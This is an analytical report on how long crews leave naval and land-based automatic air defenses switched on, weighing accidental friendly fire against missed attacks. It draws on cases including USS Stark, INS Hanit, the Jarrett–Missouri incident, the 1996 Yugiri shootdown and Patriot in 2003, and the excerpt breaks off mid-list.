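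A defense that fires without approval may not need a new rule. It can already fit the exception in the 2023 directive if an operator supervises it and it protects a crewed base from a swarm. If no one supervises it, it would need senior review, but the directive does not ban it. NSPM-11 came ten months after Gainey spoke, and the published accounts do not connect the two.

The Pentagon has since made it easier to get permission to use counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of November 5, 2026, in which Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use the weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force. This gives cautious officials a reason to approve requests. Vincent reports no change to people's role in firing the weapons.

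## How long do automatic modes stay on?

The best evidence on how long crews leave automatic modes on comes from interviews with officers and includes no dataset or log of activation times. In the most direct statement, Captain Galluch told Scharre that he was very comfortable sailing for months with no active doctrine, provided that it was set up, tested and ready. He said that a ship never sails with weapons doctrine active unless its crew expects a fight.

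Galluch, who had made several deployments to the Persian Gulf, reasoned that a crew can launch a missile quickly in Manual and can activate doctrine quickly if needed, while every hour with doctrine active carries some risk of an accidental launch. He said captains constantly weigh that risk against being ready to fire.

He said this in 2018 or earlier, before US ships came under regular missile attack in the Red Sea. His remark is about patrols on which an attack is unlikely, and it doesn't cover how long doctrine stays on once a captain expects one. Ships on such patrols can still be attacked, as USS Stark was.

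His remark covers Aegis doctrine only. For the other systems, the warning time suggests how long crews might need the mode on, though not how long they actually leave it on:

- **Phalanx:** A ship that expects fast missiles would have to leave the gun in automatic for as long as it is within their reach, which could mean days or weeks.
- **Land-based Phalanx:** A mortar attack can come at any hour and gives less than half a minute of warning, so the gun has to be ready around the clock. Crews might still hold fire for short periods while aircraft take off or land.
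- **Iron Dome:** Crews normally approve each interception, so what lasts for days is the alert. If the system has a fully automatic mode, a crew would need it mainly during large salvos, which last seconds or minutes.

### What makes crews switch a mode off

One reason to limit time in automatic modes is that a missile launch can injure anyone nearby on deck. Commander Jeremy Robertson, who led the destroyer USS Carney in the Red Sea, said his crew checked that nobody was on the open decks before firing (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). One of his sailors told Task & Purpose that he heard an order to "clear the weatherdecks" and, immediately afterwards, missiles leaving the ship.

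With the key at green, Auto-Special may fire before anyone can order the crew off the open decks, so a captain who leaves the mode on probably has to keep those decks empty the whole time. That would stop much of the ship's routine work, even if the system never makes a mistake.

Friendly jets return to a carrier in groups, so an escort could also switch off its riskiest rules while they land and switch them on again afterwards. Helicopters add a problem because they land on the escort itself. TWZ reports that on the night USS Gettysburg shot down a US jet, the cruiser had to reduce its main radar's coverage for a helicopter landing until shortly before it fired. A doctrine statement might stay active during such a landing but have no track to act on in the area the radar no longer covered.

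Maintenance also takes weapons and sensors out of use. Sailors on the destroyer USS Laboon told Janes that heat and humidity made the work tiring and that the Red Sea made Aegis harder to maintain. Technicians presumably have to make a weapon safe before they work on it, though the sailors did not say that they had switched off any automatic mode.

Nearby ships and decoys are also plausible reasons, though the only evidence for them here is how the weapons work. If a missile flies low between a destroyer and the merchant ship it is escorting, the destroyer's Phalanx may fire toward the merchant ship. An automatic gun might also waste ammunition on decoys in the air around its ship.

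### On watch in the Red Sea

The Houthis, an armed movement that controls part of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in the fall of 2023. Officers interviewed for *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) said that 10 to 20 sailors are on watch at a time in the combat information center. One officer said stress was high "from the moment you enter the theater until you leave".

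This means that a crew can be at high readiness for months, but it doesn't show that automatic fire was on for that long. The fighting took much less time. On October 19, 2023, Carney shot down 15 drones and four land-attack cruise missiles in what the US Navy calls a 10-hour standoff, an average of one every 32 minutes. On December 26, Laboon and US fighter jets destroyed 17 drones and missiles in 10 hours, according to Nieberg.

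At those average rates, a crew could approve every shot. The attacks may have come in bunches, but Navy Times (2024) reported that intercepts until then had largely involved one or two targets at a time. By the earlier Aegis calculation, that is too few targets to saturate a crew in Semi-Auto.

Individual decisions were still fast. Robertson said that the process for a ballistic missile took nine to 20 seconds, including the check for people on deck. In Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, from a February 2024 CBS program, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper says a destroyer captain has nine to 15 seconds to decide. Commander Justin Smith of USS Mason said that his crew could see such missiles when they were one to two minutes away. A junior officer on another destroyer gave a wider range, from seconds to minutes, in Good Morning America's *What it's like aboard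 a US warship on the front lines*.

Cooper put the ballistic missiles' speed at about 3,000 miles an hour, or 1,340 m/s. At that speed, a missile one minute away is about 80 km from the ship. If the captain takes 15 seconds to approve the shot and the interceptor averages 900 m/s, the two meet about 24 km from the ship (treating the paths as straight lines). A person has time to approve a shot at a single missile of this kind, even though it is faster than any in the earlier examples, because it flies high and radar detects it early.

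Smith described the decision to fire as his own, which suggests that people approved at least some of the Red Sea shots. Auto-Special rules could still have been active as a backup. Robertson declined to say which weapons Carney had used.

A tired watch is more likely to overlook a missile, which is a reason to leave the automatic mode on, but it is also less likely to notice that the mode is about to fire at a friendly aircraft. A former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that crews delete false radar contacts so routinely that they "could end up dropping a missile". Some of these contacts appear to approach the ship at 780 knots (about 400 m/s) and then vanish, so they could mislead an automatic rule as well as a person.

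Drones are harder to classify than missiles. An active-duty officer told Ziezulewicz that he could identify a missile from Yemen by its origin and speed, while drones "just act like airplanes". The former captain added that the radar or the watch could swap the tracks of a drone and a friendly jet on the same bearing and at the same range. A captain who wanted some automatic protection during a long patrol could keep a narrow rule for fast missiles active and have the crew decide whether to engage drones.

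### USS Gravely, January 2024

At about 11:30 p.m. local time on January 30, 2024, the Houthis fired an anti-ship cruise missile toward the Red Sea, and the destroyer USS Gravely shot it down. CENTCOM (2024), the US command for the Middle East, did not say in its release which weapon the ship used or how close the missile came. Four officials told CNN that the missile came within a mile of the ship and that Phalanx destroyed it (*US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*). US destroyers had intercepted earlier missiles at eight miles or more, and this was the first time one had needed Phalanx since the attacks began.

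A senior defense official confirmed to Navy Times that Gravely had used Phalanx and that the missile had come within a nautical mile (1.85 km) of the ship. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives an estimated speed of around 1,100 km/h (306 m/s) for Houthi cruise missiles. At that speed, the missile was five or six seconds from the ship.

These accounts don't include Phalanx's mode, and the distance is consistent with either automatic or manual. If the gun's rounds average 900 m/s, it has to fire when the missile is about 2.2 km away to hit it at one statute mile, or 2.5 km away to hit it at one nautical mile. In manual mode, an operator who received a recommendation to fire when the missile was 3.6 km away, as on the older Phalanx, would have had about four or five seconds to respond, which an alert operator could do. Automatic mode seems somewhat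 more likely, because a ship under frequent missile attack had a strong reason not to let its last defense depend on an operator responding that quickly.

It is also unclear why the missile got so close. The official declined to explain but rejected the idea that Houthi attacks had become more sophisticated. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, suggested to Navy Times that the missile may have flown low and appeared late, or that Gravely's other weapons may have missed it. The Maritime Executive points out that the command did not specify whether the missile was aimed at Gravely.

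Some close calls leave more time. In June 2025, a drone came too close to the destroyer USS Thomas Hudner for the ship's missiles, so the crew used the five-inch gun, according to Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026). A drone flying at 50 m/s takes about 32 seconds to cover the last mile.

### Operations in 2026

On May 7, 2026, Iranian forces attacked the destroyers USS Truxtun, USS Rafael Peralta and USS Mason with missiles, drones and small boats in the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM (2026) said nothing hit the destroyers. According to Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Confirms Iranian Attack on U.S. Navy Destroyers in Strait of Hormuz*, this appears to be the first time the US military has formally confirmed an attack on its destroyers during a transit.

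Officials told CBS News that the ships fired their five-inch guns and Phalanx over several hours while gun teams on deck shot at the boats. Apache helicopters also attacked. The crews therefore had two of the usual reasons to switch an automatic mode off, people on deck and friendly aircraft nearby, but they also had good reason to want it on. CBS News does not report which mode Phalanx was in. The crews could have kept it in manual for the slow boats and switched to automatic when missiles appeared.

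Such operations are tiring even when nothing hits the ship. Richard Kolko, a retired Navy commander, told News4JAX (2026) that the strain builds quickly when a crew goes to general quarters, with everyone at a battle station. A crew can't keep that up for a whole deployment, so it may be more likely to use automatic modes between alarms, when fewer people are watching.

The destroyer USS Spruance shot down 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during its 2026 deployment, according to *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026). Iran has also claimed successes, and CENTCOM rejected one such claim in September (*US denies Iranian claims of strikes on two navy destroyers*, Naval Today, 2026).

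### When is the mode worth its risk?

The following break-even calculation is illustrative, and all its inputs are assumptions. Suppose that:

- friendly aircraft pass the ship twice an hour
- the automatic mode has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly firing on each pass
- the mode raises the ship's chance of surviving an attack by 20 percentage points
- shooting down a friendly aircraft is as bad as losing the ship

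Then:

break-even hours between attacks = (gain in survival × loss if the ship is hit) ÷ (passes per hour × chance of error × loss from a mistake)

With equal losses, this is 0.20 ÷ (2 × 0.0001), or 1,000 hours. The mode is worth leaving on only if attacks come more often than about once in 1,000 hours, or roughly six weeks. In that time, there would be an average of 0.2 mistaken shootings, and the mode would prevent an average of 0.2 losses in the one attack.

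Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others. The last two rows measure losses in lives.

| Assumption changed | The mode pays if attacks come more often than once in |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 hours |
| 20 friendly passes an hour, as near a busy carrier | 100 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of error per pass | 100 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 chance of error per pass | 10,000 hours |
| Survival improves by 5 points | 250 hours |
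| Survival improves by 50 points | 2,500 hours |
| A mistake kills 2 people, a hit on the ship kills 50 | 25,000 hours |
| A mistake kills 300 people, a hit on the ship kills 50 | 167 hours |

How long an automatic mode should stay on depends heavily on what it might hit by mistake. A mode that could hit only a two-seat fighter can stay on even when attacks are very rare, while one that could hit an airliner is justified only when attacks are much more frequent. The risk of error should include only what the mode adds, since crews also make mistakes without it. If automatic fire made fewer mistakes than the crew, the mode would be worth leaving on at any rate of attack.

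Carney engaged Houthi weapons 51 times in nearly eight months, or about once every 115 hours. If Spruance's 16 kills came over about six months, it averaged one every 275 hours. Both rates are well above the break-even rate in the first row, which seems to favor leaving the mode on.

But these rates probably overstate the danger to the ships. Officials said Carney's 51 engagements were against weapons aimed at commercial ships, and Cooper said that only a small percentage of Houthi attacks were directed at US Navy ships. If 5% of Carney's engagements had been against threats to the ship itself, it would have faced one about every 2,300 hours, too seldom to justify the mode. For Spruance, counting only the four cruise missiles gives one every 1,100 hours, close to break-even. Protecting merchant ships also has value, but a rule limited to objects heading for the destroyer would not protect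 them.

Averages also hide how unevenly attacks arrive. If Carney's total includes October 19, more than a third of its engagements came on that one day. A captain can switch the mode on for the dangerous hours and off for the rest, and under the original assumptions this greatly reduces the risk:

| Time with the mode on | Friendly passes | Chance of at least one mistaken shooting |
|---|---|---|
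| One 10-hour attack | 20 | 0.2% |
| 100 selected hours | 200 | 2% |
| A whole six-month deployment | 8,760 | 58% |

This works only if something warns the crew. Rear Admiral Mark Miguez, who commanded the USS Dwight D. Eisenhower carrier strike group, said in the CBS program that a missile launch would often follow five or ten minutes after his ships detected a Houthi surveillance drone. If a crew switched the mode on for ten minutes after each sighting, the benefit would outweigh the risk as long as more than about 1 in 6,000 sightings led to an attack on the ship. If a faulty IFF system raised the chance of error to 1 in 100 per pass, the threshold would rise to 1 in 60, but a crew unaware of the fault would have no reason to apply it.

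## What happened when automatic defenses were left off?

When a ship's automatic modes are off, someone has to recognize an attack in time to switch them on. Nobody did so on the US frigate Stark in 1987 or the Israeli corvette Hanit in 2006, and missiles killed a total of 41 sailors on the two ships.

A working defense can fail to fire for three reasons:

- The crew has no warning, either that an attack is possible or that one is under way.
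- Someone has deliberately kept the mode off, because of what it might hit by mistake or because the danger seems remote.
- The crew has signs of an attack but switches the mode on too late or not at all.

### USS Stark, May 17, 1987

Stark was patrolling international waters in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the Navy's formal investigation. The timeline below follows a redacted copy of his report that the U.S. Navy (2018) released under the Freedom of Information Act. The launch distance comes from *Stark Report*, an analysis in the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, a private association for naval professionals. All times are approximate.

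| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:15 p.m. | Captain Glenn Brindel learns that an Iraqi jet is flying south over the Gulf. He tells the tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, to watch it closely. |
| 8:50 | The sailor who operates Phalanx goes to the toilet without telling Moncrief. |
| 8:58 | Stark's own radar detects the jet. Brindel goes to his cabin at about this time, and nobody tells him of the contact. |
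| 9:03 | The jet is 80 km away. A radar operator asks to send it a warning, and Moncrief replies, "No, wait." |
| 9:05 | The jet turns toward Stark from 60 km away. Nobody in the combat information center notices. |
| 9:07 | The jet launches an Exocet, a French-made anti-ship missile, from 42 km. Moncrief notices the turn, sends for the captain and orders a warning. |
| 9:08 | The jet launches another Exocet. Stark radios two warnings, and a sailor goes to arm the decoy launchers. |
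| 9:09 | One missile hits the ship, and the other hits 20 to 30 seconds later. |

Thirty-seven sailors died. Stark never fired a weapon or launched a decoy.

### What state was the gun in?

Sharp found that Phalanx was in stand-by during the entire attack. Nobody put it even in manual.

Three days after the attack, Brindel gave reporters a different account. The Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* reports him saying that the crew normally kept the gun in manual, because in automatic it might shoot at friendly low-flying aircraft, and was switching it to automatic when the first missile hit. Sharp's finding is more credible because his team questioned the sailors on watch. Brindel told the reporters he was in the command center, but he had been in his cabin until the first hit.

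Unnamed officials also said that a gun in manual mode should have sounded an alarm when its radar picked up a target, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. Brindel said he had received no such warning, which is consistent with the gun being in stand-by. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's analysis, the crew did not put Phalanx in stand-by until 9:08, so it may have been off before that. The gun never reached automatic mode in any of these accounts.

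Several people could have changed the mode. The operator was away, but the senior fire control technician and Moncrief were both in the room. The executive officer, the ship's second in command, was also there, having come in at 9:04 to discuss paperwork. He had authority in writing to direct Moncrief in an emergency, but he did not ask what was happening. Two minutes before the first hit, he was sitting at the weapons control console, and an ensign who needed it had to ask him to move.

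According to a news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, a Pentagon spokesman said Phalanx could fire within five seconds if the crew had already energized it. But he added that a ship at Stark's level of alert would not typically have its weapons energized.

### Why did nobody switch it on?

The crew had plenty of warning about the jet. A US radar plane had been following it for about an hour, and another American ship repeatedly reported that the jet was flying the pattern Iraq used to attack ships. Before Stark entered the Gulf, briefers had said that a deliberate attack on a US warship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. The rules of engagement allowed the captain to fire in self-defense and included the sentence, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

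According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Iraqi aircraft had flown about 330 such missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, but had never attacked an American warship. Moncrief assumed this jet would pass no closer than 20 km, even after an operator told him to expect 7 km.

Commanders had also urged restraint. According to Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012), Brindel said they had repeatedly told every captain in the Gulf about a US warship that nearly shot down an Iranian airliner in about 1985. Navy officials could not immediately confirm the story.

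The crew also disagreed about how alert the ship was supposed to be. Brindel believed he had set condition yellow, which normally means an attack is probable. Moncrief and the ensign believed it was white, meaning an attack is unlikely.

The crew had much poorer warning of the missiles themselves. A lookout saw a bright light at the moment of launch, but the crew took it for something on the surface. Stark had a receiver designed to detect the radar in an incoming missile, but neither operator saw a missile warning. The main operator had turned off the receiver's audible alarm because it sounded too easily and distracted him.

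Brindel later said the ship's radars and electronics "did not function as advertised" (Los Angeles Times, *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*). He may be right about how they performed against the missiles. But Moncrief saw the jet turn toward the ship about two minutes before the first hit, and he could have ordered the gun into automatic without detecting a missile.

Stark's defense therefore failed mainly because nobody switched the gun on in time. Brindel's practice of avoiding automatic fire explains why the gun was not in automatic earlier in the evening, but not why it was in stand-by with nobody at the console.

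An industry source disputed Brindel's reason for that practice, telling the Los Angeles Times that crews could program Phalanx to target only objects moving at a missile's speed. But an Exocet flies at about 600 miles an hour (268 m/s), so this setting would not protect a jet flying at that speed.

### Would automatic mode have saved Stark?

Even in automatic mode, Stark's only Phalanx might not have stopped the missiles on the course the ship was steering. They came from about 30° to the left of the bow, and the gun stood near the stern, on the roof of the helicopter hangar, behind the rest of the superstructure.

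NavWeaps lists the mount as turning about 150° to each side. If its center position faces directly aft, then:

blind angle on each side of the bow = 180° − 150° = 30°

The missiles were therefore almost exactly at the edge of the area the gun could not reach, and the public record isn't precise enough to show which side they were on. Because they were heading for the forward part of the ship, their bearing from the gun would also have shifted toward the bow as they approached. A missile aimed 50 m ahead of the gun, for example, would have moved from 29° off the bow at 1.5 km to 27° at 500 m.

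Turning 30° to the right would have solved this by putting the missiles 60° off the bow, well inside the gun's arc. At an assumed 1.5° per second, the turn would have taken 20 seconds, and Moncrief had about two minutes. Sharp found that Stark held its course of 300° throughout.

Phalanx had also intermittently failed one of its operating tests, a fault that technicians later traced to a wrongly connected wire in the circuit that measures the gun's elevation. The crew had not fired the gun for eight weeks, although a calibration firing was due every month, because they wrongly believed they could fire it only in an approved gunnery area. Unnamed officials nevertheless insisted that the gun would have worked in automatic mode.

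If it did work, the attack was a fairly manageable one. The missiles were 20 to 30 seconds apart, or 5 to 8 km at their speed, so the gun could have finished with one before the other came within range. Suppose that it had a 70% chance of destroying each missile it could reach:

| | Chance of stopping both missiles | Chance of stopping at least one |
|---|---|---|
| After a turn | 49% | 91% |
| On the original course, with even odds that the gun could reach them | 25% | 46% |

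Stopping only one of the two missiles would still have left the ship badly damaged. Sharp found that the missile whose warhead did not explode did more harm than the other, because it carried its burning propellant deeper into the ship.

The official verdicts are consistent with these odds. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports Sharp's conclusion that the ship's combat system, "if properly employed", could have defended it without taking the first hit. The House Armed Services Committee, quoted by Time, concluded that no action could have ruled out a hit but that the crew could have made one less likely. Sharp was judging the whole system, including missiles that could have shot down the jet. To use those, Moncrief would have had to decide that a supposedly friendly pilot was about to attack. He could have switched Phalanx to automatic without deciding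 that, because it would have fired only at something already close to the ship.

Manual mode might also have been enough. If the ship had turned and an operator had been at the console, the operator would have had about eight seconds to fire at each missile as it flew from 3.6 km to 1.5 km. These figures use the ranges of a later Phalanx version. The Stark attack is therefore strong evidence for having a gun ready but weaker evidence for letting it fire automatically.

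Three days earlier, the crew of the destroyer USS Coontz had handled an approaching Iraqi jet differently. When it came within 39 miles, they asked it to identify itself, turned the ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The jet never turned toward them, so nobody knows whether these steps would have stopped an attack.

### INS Hanit, July 14, 2006

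Hanit was patrolling off Beirut during Israel's war with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, when a C-802 missile hit the ship near its helicopter landing pad and killed four sailors. Iran had upgraded the Chinese-made missile and supplied it to Hezbollah, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intel. flaw to blame in INS Hanit attack*. Hanit carried Barak, an Israeli point-defense missile system, but the system was not active.

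Greenberg reported in *Inquiry* that the navy first said, the day after the attack, that it had not known of any missile threat in the area and that the interception system was off because Israeli aircraft were flying there.

A committee led by Nir Maor, a reserve brigadier general, later found that the intelligence existed but had not reached the people who needed it. Military Intelligence said it had told the navy in 2003 that Hezbollah had such missiles, but navy officials told the committee that they had not known. On the morning of the attack, one navy official raised the possibility of Iranian missiles because of a "gut feeling". Senior officers on the ship called the threat "imaginary and groundless", according to The Jerusalem Post.

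Ynet's *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat* reports that about an hour before the missile hit, an officer switched off some of the ship's defenses without telling the captain. Defense News, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Don’t Blame the Ship*, identified him as the electronic warfare officer and said he had put the active defenses in standby. The Jerusalem Post calls him a senior naval officer, but Ynet's *Officers reprimanded over Hanit vessel incident* calls him a junior one. The accounts of the inquiry agree that the shutdown was deliberate.

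His motive is less certain. In the navy's first account, the reason appears to be the risk to Israeli aircraft. The navy later said, in Ynet's *IDF source*, that it did not know Hezbollah had the C-802. Both could be true, since an officer who expects no missiles has little reason to accept any risk to friendly aircraft.

Barak might well have stopped the missile. Defense News reported that Barak had intercepted more than 95% of targets in thousands of simulations and dozens of live firings. That record probably overstates its chances against a surprise attack, since crews in a live test normally know a target is coming.

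### What changed afterward

The US Navy modified its rules of engagement for the Gulf after the attack on Stark, though Sharp's report does not describe the changes and his recommendations are blacked out. Brindel and Moncrief accepted reprimands and left the service. Brindel later said that Stark's fate had probably influenced the captain of USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner the year after the attack.

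The better-documented changes concern surviving a hit. The Navy prepared smoke-clearing fans, portable telephones and firefighting equipment for its ships in the Gulf. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Was Ready* (1988) points out that the crew's drills had never simulated so much damage, and advises planners to include every complication they can think of "and then double it".

Israel's chief of staff reprimanded the head of naval intelligence and the commander of Hanit's class of ships, according to Katz, in *Halutz wont oust Navy officers*. The ship's captain also received a reprimand, and his next post could not be a combat one. The officer who had switched off the defenses stayed in the military. It is less clear what Israel changed in its orders, alarms or training.

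The two ships needed different remedies, because the causes differed:

| Cause | USS Stark | INS Hanit | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | Partial: the crew knew about the jet but detected the missiles too late | Major: intelligence about the missiles had not reached the ship | Better sharing of intelligence, and an alarm with few enough false warnings that operators leave it on |
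| Deliberate choice | Partial: the captain avoided automatic fire | Major: an officer shut down the defenses | A rule that the captain must approve any shutdown |
| Failure to switch on in time | Main cause | No sign that anyone tried | An order to switch on at a fixed distance, and someone always at the console |

An order to switch the gun to automatic whenever a jet came within a set distance would have suited Stark because the crew could have followed it without noticing the jet's turn or guessing the pilot's intentions. The gun would also have spent little time in automatic. Iraq flew 330 missions in nine months, or about 1.2 a day, so even if every jet had passed near the ship and the gun had stayed in automatic for 15 minutes each time, the total would have been about 18 minutes a day.

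The same order would not have protected Hanit, whose crew had no approaching aircraft to react to. The US rule that only the captain may activate weapons doctrine on an Aegis ship would not have protected it either, because that rule restricts who can switch a mode on, and Hanit's captain needed control over who could switch the defenses off.

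## What happened when automatic defenses fired at the wrong target?

Phalanx guns and Patriot missiles have killed at least four people on their own side since 1989: an officer on a US Navy ship, two British airmen and an American pilot. Forty-one sailors died on Stark and Hanit with the defenses off. Judging which policy is safer would also require knowing how long the weapons have spent in automatic mode and how many attacks they stopped in that mode.

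### USS El Paso and USS Iwo Jima, 1989

On October 11, 1989, two US amphibious ships, El Paso and Iwo Jima, were holding a gunnery exercise in the Atlantic about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. Rounds or fragments from El Paso's Phalanx hit Iwo Jima, killing its navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor.

The Navy first said only that unidentified objects from the gun had struck the two men. According to the usual later account, the gun hit its target, a drone, then fired at it again as it fell, and the second burst hit Iwo Jima.

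If this account is right, the gun was probably in automatic mode, because in manual mode an operator would have had to fire again at a drone that was already falling. It isn't clear who chose the mode.

A falling drone can still meet the gun's conditions. The last step of the Phalanx firing cycle is to assess whether the target is destroyed, and a drone that has lost a wing may still be a large object moving toward the ship. Suppose it was flying at 200 m/s, 100 m above the sea, when the gun hit it. Ignoring air resistance:

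time to reach the water = √(2 × height ÷ g) = √(200 ÷ 9.81) = 4.5 s

In that time it could travel another 900 m toward the ship. Continuing to fire makes sense against a real missile, since a damaged one may still reach the ship with its fuel and warhead.

The second burst is more dangerous to other ships, because the gun follows the target down toward the surface. Treating the rounds' path as a straight line:

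height of the line of fire at the other ship = gun height + distance to the other ship × (drone height − gun height) ÷ distance to the drone

Suppose a ship's gun is 15 m above the water, with a drone 1 km away and another ship 1.5 km away in the same direction. When the drone is at an altitude of 100 m, the line of fire passes more than 140 m above the water at the other ship. When the drone has fallen to 30 m, the line passes less than 40 m above the water there, and real rounds would drop below it. The other ship is then in danger even though the gun is still aimed at the right target.

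An operator could hardly have reacted in time, because Phalanx fires a 100-round burst in about two seconds at its lower rate. It would have been more reliable to keep Iwo Jima out of the line of fire wherever the gun might follow the drone, including as the drone fell.

### USS Jarrett and USS Missouri, 1991

On February 25, 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett was escorting the battleship USS Missouri, which was shelling Iraqi forces off Kuwait. Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of small strips that reflect radar and can lure a missile away from a ship. Jarrett's Phalanx, which was in automatic mode, fired a short burst at the chaff, and some of the rounds hit Missouri.

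Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds struck the ship, according to the US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*. Jarrett was two to three miles away, so the rounds had lost most of their energy. All but one bounced off and left dents. The other went through thin metal and crossed a guest cabin without injuring anyone.

Accounts differ on what was happening at the time. The Pentagon places the burst during a real attack, in which Iraq launched a Silkworm anti-ship missile and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down. *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* (Parken, 2023) places it that afternoon, after Gloucester had left. According to Parken, the crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned that a missile was probably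 coming. Missouri then launched chaff, which fell between the two American ships.

Parken's timing is more convincing. He explains that Jarrett did not fire in the morning because the Silkworm was outside the gun's range, while the Pentagon was investigating exposure to depleted uranium, and the hour hardly mattered for that. But he relies heavily on a history blog. If he is right, there was no missile when Jarrett fired, and a mistaken report about smoke led within minutes to gunfire at a friendly ship.

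It is less clear why the chaff met the gun's conditions for firing. The US Department of Defense writes that the gun malfunctioned "for some reason". A drifting chaff cloud moves at about wind speed, far too slowly to resemble a missile. But the cartridge that carries the chaff flies much faster, and the cloud spreads quickly when the cartridge bursts, so the radar may briefly have detected something moving fast toward Jarrett.

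Chaff does not always set off an automatic Phalanx. Parken reports that during the morning attack, Missouri's crew switched the ship's four mounts to automatic and launched countermeasures, and none of the guns fired. Either the afternoon's chaff moved differently relative to Jarrett, or Jarrett's gun had a fault.

Neither account mentions any change to the gun or to procedures afterward. Missouri could have warned Jarrett by radio before launching the chaff, but a crew expecting a missile has to launch chaff within seconds, which is also when the escort most needs its gun.

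If the gun's settings allowed it, Jarrett's crew could instead have blocked fire toward Missouri. At 4 km, a ship 270 m long takes up at most 4° of the horizon, so a blocked sector with a 5° margin on each side would cover 14°, or about 4% of the full circle. This would have left a small gap in Jarrett's defense. The crew would also have had to move the sector whenever either ship turned. An outdated sector would have left Missouri exposed to Jarrett's fire and blocked fire in a direction where it might be needed.

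### The Japanese destroyer Yugiri, 1996

On June 4, 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down a US Navy A-6E attack jet during RIMPAC, a large naval exercise in the Pacific. The jet was towing a target for Yugiri's Phalanx. The jet's two crew members, Lieutenant Commander William Royster and Lieutenant Keith Douglas, ejected, and a boat from Yugiri picked them up within minutes. Royster needed surgery for cuts on his face.

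After a Japanese ship accidentally shot down a U.S. Navy plane in 1996, Japanese officials first said that the gun's programming should have prevented it from hitting the plane but that something had gone wrong, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). Four months later, Japan's official investigation found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before anyone had contacted the jet to confirm its position, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The investigation also faulted the captain for missing the officer's mistake.

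Whether the early order or the gun's choice of target was decisive depends partly on the length of the tow cable. TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that the jet was flying at 340 knots (175 m/s), 700 feet above the sea. US officials said the target was about 2.5 miles (4 km) behind the jet, while a Japanese official said the cable was only 100 m long.

With 4 km of cable, the target reaches the ship 23 seconds after the towing jet. The crew could have waited until the jet had passed overhead. The target would still have been 4 km away, just outside the 3.6 km range at which a Phalanx Block 1 opens fire. An officer who orders fire before then releases the gun while the jet is the nearest object approaching the ship.

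If the cable was 100 m long, the target would have reached the ship only 0.6 seconds after the jet, and live firing would have endangered the jet however well the officer timed the order. Neither navy would probably have planned such a test, so the American figure is more plausible.

The early order was probably decisive, since a delay of about 20 seconds would have saved the jet. But the mount, not the officer, selected the jet. This was predictable because the intended target was only about six feet long, while the jet was larger, closer and flying toward the ship, and the mount probably had no IFF equipment of its own. The exercise relied on the crew to release the gun only when the jet was out of danger.

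The gun's mode is also uncertain, because the order to fire could have meant pressing the button in manual mode or switching the gun to automatic. Either way, the crew had little chance to cancel the order. Phalanx could fire within two seconds of detecting a target, according to The Virginian-Pilot, and it was firing 50 rounds a second.

Officials halted the use of live ammunition in the exercise, and Japan planned to discipline the two officers. The camera on later versions of Phalanx might also have helped, because the jet would have taken about 20 seconds to fly from 3.6 km to a point above the ship, long enough for an alert operator to see that the gun was aiming at the jet.

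### How Patriot works, and how often it was wrong in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can also abort a missile in flight.

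Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of the 2003 accidents. He says the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly objects fly there, and in a nuclear war the military would accept a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft.

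When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed that mode against Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles, which left too little time for a person to manage each engagement. According to Hawley, there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no shootdowns, and the Army came out of the war too confident in the mode.

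During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly jets. In a third case, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The coalition deployed 41 US Army Patriot batteries and 13 from partner countries, though some counts put the total above 60. Coalition aircraft made more than 41,000 flights.

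These figures can make Patriot look either very accurate or very dangerous:

- share of sorties that ended in a mistaken shootdown: 2 ÷ 41,000, or about 1 in 20,000
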